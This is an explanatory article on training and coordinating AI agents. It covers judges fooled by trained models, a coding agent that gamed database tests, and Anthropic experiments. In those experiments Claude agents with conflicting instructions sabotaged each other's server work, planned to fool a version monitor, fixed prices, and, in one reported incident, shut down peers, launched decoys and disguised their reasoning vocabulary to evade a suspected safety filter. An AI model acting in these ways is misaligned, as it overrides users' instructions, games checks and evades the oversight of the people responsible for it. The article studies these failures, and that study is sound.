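| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong work that judges accepted | Judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
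| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up less accurate than random guessing, which would have been right 50% of the time because each question had two possible answers.

The judges still made an effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests. But its faulty programs were more tangled, so the judges relied on tests instead of reading the code, and some of those programs passed every test they wrote. In one example, the judge accepted the trained model's program, which passed 27 percent of the problem's full set of tests, and rejected the original model's, which passed 58 percent. Training had improved what the reward measured, much as an optimizer uses up a tolerance.

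The prover-verifier game probably turned out better because its reward depended on whether the answer was correct and its checker kept learning from the prover's latest mistakes. Wen and colleagues' rewards depended only on approval or a few easy tests, and stayed fixed.

Neither feature seems to be enough alone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often. But Kirchner and colleagues got their unreadable solutions with the same kind of reward. They also tried retraining the verifier while rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no better. This result also comes from the flawed pilot.

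### Coders and testers

Programming suits this kind of training because a computer can run every program against every test. One agent writes code and another writes tests, but they may find ways to earn rewards without doing either well. Suppose the task is to double a number. A tester rewarded when code passes has reason to write weak tests, such as one that expects 0 for an input of 0, which also accepts code that squares the number. A tester rewarded when code fails has reason to write incorrect tests, such as one that expects 11 for an input of 5, which rejects all correct code.

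*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write both code and unit tests, using a method called CURE. The model's code earns rewards only for passing trusted tests that come with each problem, so the model can't raise those rewards by writing easy tests. The trusted tests also sort the programs into right and wrong ones, and this sorting determines the reward for each test the model writes. With four right programs and six wrong ones, the rewards would be as follows.

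| Result of the new test | Reward |
|---|---|
| All four right programs pass and five wrong ones fail | 5 |
| Every program passes | 0 |
| Every program fails | 0 |
| A right program fails and three wrong ones pass | −3 |

The reward is based on how much more often right programs pass the new tests than wrong programs do:

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

Here p is the chance that a new test is correct, a is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b is the chance that it passes an incorrect one. If p = 0.8, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, μ is 0.54, and with enough tests the right program will almost always get the higher score. If p = 0.4, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, μ is −0.04, and adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to win.

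CURE raised the accuracy of the model's code by 5.3 percent, and by 9.0 percent when the model wrote several programs and chose the one that passed the most tests the model had written.

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train one model to write code and a separate model to test it, with opposed rewards. They argue that a single model doing both jobs will write trivial tests if it can read its own code, because the reward for passing outweighs the penalty for weak testing. The separate tester gets a higher reward when the code fails, so it can safely read the code and look for weaknesses.

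A program prevents impossible tests by running each one on a known correct solution and replacing any wrong expected answer. Half of the tester's reward depends on how many of its tests were valid before these corrections. Training became unstable when validity wasn't rewarded, and the tests became trivial without a reward for difficulty.

In one example, the task was to find every set of three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The code passed the human-written tests, but the tester learned to try lists with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, and these showed that the code mishandled duplicate sets.

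The table shows the average accuracy of the code after different kinds of training. Model size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | No extra training | Human-written tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 beat human-written tests by about one percentage point at most, which is still useful because people no longer have to write the tests. But the method relies heavily on the known solution. On a separate benchmark, the accuracy of the largest tester's tests rose only from 28 to 37 percent.

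*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without known answers. It runs the model's programs against the model's own tests and looks for a group of programs and tests that agree. Programs in that group earn a reward. A test earns 1 point if a program from the group passes it, plus a bonus for catching *mutants*, which are copies of the program with small deliberate errors. A trivial test earns no bonus because it catches no mutants, and an impossible test doesn't earn the 1 point because no program passes it.

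The second safeguard looks weak. As the formula is written, a test that every program fails still gets the full bonus for catching mutants, and that bonus grows from 1 to 1.5 points during training. By the end, such a test would score higher than a correct test that catches fewer than a third of the mutants.

The results still improved, by 14.5 percent for code generation and 15.6 percent for test generation on one model. The rule for finding the trustworthy group became less suitable as the model changed, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift. Readjusting the rule with just ten problems with known answers raised the gains to 21.6 and 24.3 percent. These are relative gains on different benchmarks from Code-A1's, so they don't show which method is better.

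Other researchers have one agent plant bugs for another to fix, and run into similar trouble. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), simple instructions led to superficial one-line bugs. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that rewards based only on tests can lead to unrealistic bugs, and uses a collection of reference bugs to guide training. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a frozen teacher model attempts the same repairs as the student, which can help show whether a bug is fixable.

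### Mistakes that both sides share

Agreement between a coder and a tester means little if they misunderstand the task in the same way. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a model to read "at most 7" as "less than 7," then had it write its own problems and learn from its answers to them. When the answer key came from running the model's own code, the model repeated the error in all 431 checkable problems from one round. Further training never raised the share of correct answers above 3 percent.

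They then took the answer key from code written by a copy of the model without the planted error. After three rounds, the share of correct answers rose to between 23 and 58 percent in four runs. This is a favorable case, because the researchers knew that the second model didn't share the mistake. Real teams often use copies of one model and can't be sure that one copy doesn't share another's mistakes.

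The correction also introduced a new error. When the limit wasn't in the list, the model increasingly counted the next number above it. For example, in a list of 3, 5 and 8, it might count the 8 as "at most 7." The training problems almost never included such lists, and a test of only the cases the model used to get wrong would have missed the new error.

Some errors were too consistent to correct this way. The method trains only on problems that the model gets right in some but not all of its eight attempts. If the model makes the same mistake every time, even a perfect answer key gives it almost nothing to learn from.

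### A database that stored nothing

At a 2026 conference, Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, described a coding agent that had made a simple database about six times faster (Lorica, 2026, *One question I'd ask every team building agents*). The agent had noticed that the test data followed a predictable pattern, so it changed the database to store nothing and recalculate each value on request. The database still passed every correctness test.

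*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stoica's group, traces this failure to two gaps. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The researchers admit they hadn't thought to specify that the database must store the values users give it. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in the real world. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not an AI model.) The test used predictable values, but real users can store anything.

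Narrowing one gap doesn't necessarily narrow the other. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this shortcut but left the written requirements incomplete. Adding the storage requirement wouldn't have been enough if the tests had kept using predictable values.

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish both from an *evaluation gap*, in which a check accepts a program that breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions. A formal proof can close this gap, but it can't show that the requirements or the assumed conditions are right.

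Joint training mainly helps with the evaluation gap. A tester that could read the database's code might well try an unpredictable value, and comparing the result with a working database would reveal the failure. But the working database would then supply the missing requirement. If it lost its data in a crash, and no test included one, neither agent would learn that surviving a crash mattered. A second agent reviewing the same incomplete requirements could miss this too.

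Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either outer gap as closed while people's needs and the world keep changing. They recommend watching how software behaves in use, revising the requirements, assumptions and tests when people object, and letting the agents try again. People often can't state a requirement until they see it broken. For example, a company may realize that refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed a four-figure refund.

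## Claude agents given incompatible instructions for one server

Contradictory requirements are harder to deal with than a missing one, which a company can add once someone notices it. They are especially hard when they come from different people who each have their own agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, so at most one could succeed. The agents that routed robots also got in each other's way, but one plan could satisfy all of them.

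In Anthropic's tests, agents on every model began sabotaging their rivals. Mythos 5, the most capable model tested, nearly always ended the conflict with a truce, but some truces gave one user everything and the other two nothing. The best available outcome was for the agents to recognize the conflict and ask a person to settle it, which some did.

### Three migrations of one program

The program was a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server and handles its data. The three agents each worked on their own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the Python backend ran on a fourth machine. One agent was told to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

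Each agent could see that something kept interfering with its work, which could have been a saboteur or a colleague's agent with a different assignment. The agents quickly assumed sabotage and fought back. They disabled each other's accounts on the server and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs. Some installed harmful code disguised as another agent's work.

One Opus 4.6 agent expected the TypeScript agent to run a monitor that would query the backend for its version. It planned to make its Rust version report "typescript" so that the monitor would leave it alone. Such a monitor has the same weakness as a manager who relies on an engineer's own mass estimate, because it relies on a report from the thing it is checking.

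The agents may have been prone to the same misreading because they were copies of one model. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their branch of the code.

### Four ways the conflict ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. The last column follows from the instructions, since the backend could have only one final language.

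| Outcome | What happened | Instructions it could satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out, for example by removing their access rights | One |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | One |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter another way | None or one |
| Unsettled | The agents were still in conflict after four hours | None reliably |

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

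The 98 percent figure measures how the runs ended, so it is little guide to how the agents behaved before then. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce, and Anthropic counts these runs as truces. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and recognized that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues," but weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would make the server unusable. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and may use force sooner.

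In many of the runs where agents coordinated, they wrote apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. An Opus 4.8 agent that had hidden a background program wrote that it had behaved badly and that its peers had "behaved with integrity".

### Why no method could satisfy all three

Methods for coordinating a design search for one that every agent can accept. Target cascading, for example, increases a multiplier that penalizes disagreement until the agents compromise. Suppose the structures agent must have a wing thickness of exactly 4, and the aerodynamics agent must have exactly 10. With a penalty weight of 1, the multiplier rises by 12 every round, to 12, 24, 36 and so on without end, because neither agent can change its thickness.

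Toyota's method of comparing ranges would also fail, but it would fail quickly, which is useful. One agent can accept only Rust, another only Go, and the third only TypeScript, so their ranges don't overlap.

Rewarding the agents for the whole team's result wouldn't determine which language to use either. Suppose each user's result counts as 1 if the backend ends up in their language and 0 if it doesn't. The total is 1 for each of the three languages, and all three outcomes are Pareto optimal. A coordinator could still help by ending the conflict, because a server that the agents keep taking over from each other may be worth 0 to everyone. But the coordinator would have no grounds for choosing a language unless someone told it whose instruction mattered most.

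The agents should therefore stop, leave the server in working order, and refer the decision to someone with authority over all three assignments. That person may also find a solution the agents can't see. Perhaps one user asked for Rust because the Python version was slow, and another asked for TypeScript because the company's programmers already know it. A fast enough TypeScript version might satisfy both, although it would go against the first user's literal instruction.

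An agent that asked for help with every obstacle would be of little use. Anthropic wants its models to work unsupervised and also to know when to defer to a person. This is difficult partly because an agent can mistake another agent's legitimate work for an obstacle to remove.

### Truces that left two users with nothing

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a contest. They compared the performance of the versions in each language, and the winner kept the codebase. In one run, the Rust agent expected Rust to win. In its reasoning, it called the contest proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to choose measurements that favored it. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

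The measurements may have been accurate, but the choice of what to measure largely decided the winner. A speed test is likely to favor Rust, while a test of how easily a team of web programmers could maintain the code would probably favor TypeScript. The Rust agent's advantage resembles that of a wing designer who invents a limit, but the agent could defend its proposal without saying anything false.

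*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent commentary, argues that the contest failed two of the three users, and that agents shouldn't be able to decide among themselves whether they have done what a user wanted. Any choice of language would have disappointed two users, so their disappointment alone doesn't prove that the agents chose badly. The stronger objection is that nobody had authorized the agents to choose.

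### Avoiding conflict by not sharing code

Agents with a common goal can avoid conflict by keeping their work separate, as Anthropic found when it asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and proposed changes to the code through pull requests.

In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both merged very few. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files.

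Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. For each file an agent works on, the score takes the share that other agents wrote, then averages these shares, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote more. Suppose an agent wrote 90 percent of one file and 10 percent of another of the same length. Other agents wrote 10 and 90 percent, so the score is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

An agent that wrote half of each file would score 0.5. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had both a fairly high score and a high rate of merging.

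Keeping parts separate can be reasonable. Mihm and colleagues recommended modular designs because large projects with many dependencies tend to oscillate. But a game's parts have to work together, and if agents never touch each other's files, there may be nobody to fix a mismatch between parts. This experiment can't show whether sharing code leads to a better product, because all the games were bad. They had confusing interfaces, were very hard to learn and ran at speeds that didn't suit people. Assigning roles to the agents, or making one the chief executive, made little difference.

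### Facts that stay with one member

When agents each own part of a design, each may know things the others don't. Anthropic tested this situation with groups of four agents that discussed two options and then voted. The facts they all had favored the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts that should have changed the decision. For example, all four might know that one supplier is cheaper and faster, while only one knows that its parts crack in cold weather.

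Mythos 5 groups chose the right option in about 85 percent of 400 runs. Groups running on the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' main difficulty was using the evidence in the decision rather than understanding it. Studies of human groups have found the same problem. People may never mention what only they know, or may drop it once the others seem to agree.

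Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter could help, but would make them easier to mislead. An engineer who receives padded estimates from some groups and honest warnings from others faces the same tradeoff. In a separate test, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could compare them to catch the liar. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

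### Sellers that agreed on prices

Some agents coordinated very well when coordination was profitable. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product with the same costs, and told each to maximize its own profit.

In theory, competition should push the price down almost to cost. Suppose each unit costs 10, and customers buy 12 units from whichever seller is cheapest. If three sellers all charge 16, each sells 4 units and makes a profit of 24. A seller that cuts its price to 15 sells all 12 units and makes 60. The others then have a reason to charge even less.

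When the agents could exchange private messages, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but the evidence is weaker because competing sellers may also end up with identical prices close to cost.

This is collusion as Hammond and colleagues use the term. Anthropic didn't test whether agents that check each other's work would make a similar deal, but the price-matching suggests that blocking private messages may not prevent such a deal if the agents can see each other's actions.

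Agents that cannot communicate can also do badly for themselves. In one run of another experiment, agents competing for a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117.

### How artificial was the conflict?

Anthropic's researchers created the migration conflict on purpose by writing contradictory instructions, not telling the agents about each other, and giving them enough control over the server to lock each other out. *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that these conditions seldom occur together in normal use, and calls the experiment closer to a stress test. The results are good evidence of what Claude agents may do once such a conflict starts, but not of how often one starts. The experiment also used only Claude models.

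Anthropic says behavior in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't identify the case. It may be one that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 had described two months earlier. A faulty setup had started several agents in the same folder to solve math problems. They shared files and a limit on how often they could call the model. Many of the agents shut down the others and tried to protect themselves, for instance by disguising the names of their programs or launching decoys. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was shutting them down because of words in their reasoning, so they began to disguise their vocabulary.

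Nobody had given those agents incompatible goals, so agents can fight over shared resources even when all of them could finish their work. Anthropic found no other such case when it monitored Mythos 5's internal use. Even the more common kinds of misbehavior it lists appeared in less than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs. The current rate is reassuring, but it depends on how often agents share a workspace, and companies are giving them more opportunities to do so.

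### Limiting the agents' power

Security specialists who commented on the experiment were mostly unsurprised. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security company BreachLock, says conflict is foreseeable when autonomous systems are given competing objectives and the means to act on them. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring human approval for sensitive actions.

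Tighter permissions would have prevented the account lockouts but not resolved the conflict, because each agent needed permission to replace the backend, and that alone let it keep overwriting the others' versions. Requiring a person to approve each replacement would work better, since that person would see the contradiction when the second request arrived.

Training may be harder to get right. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, smaller mistakes in their instructions could cause surprising conflicts, even between agents meant to cooperate. But agents trained only to cooperate might too readily drop their own task for one that a group prefers.

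Anderson also describes how Anthropic's training of Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business seems to have led the model to lie, form cartels and refuse to pay refunds in a simulated market. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

### Priorities that people set

Many conflicts between users' agents allow a compromise, but the agents may still fail to find a good one. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), 4 to 16 agents ran jobs for different researchers on a shared budget that couldn't cover them all. With Opus 5, separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 percent.

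Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't compare its judgments with people's. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a manager who looked only at the total score wouldn't notice the interference.

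Appointing a leader helped in this test, although it had made little difference to the fantasy games. *The Agents Called a Truce* suggests that the games' chief executive failed because it had no real power, such as the ability to cancel work. That can't be the whole explanation, because Paliskara and colleagues found that even a leader that could only give advice improved teams of every size. They had told the leader to maximize the value of the completed work, which gave it a basis for choosing between users.

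In another of their tests, four users each wanted a code change merged before a deadline, but there wasn't time for all four. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 81 percent of the best possible value, compared with 92 percent for a single agent. The separate agents reached 97 percent when the researchers gave them the release manager's order of priority and a leader announced at the start which change to drop. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader. The equivalent for the three migrations would have been a sentence from the server's owner naming the language.
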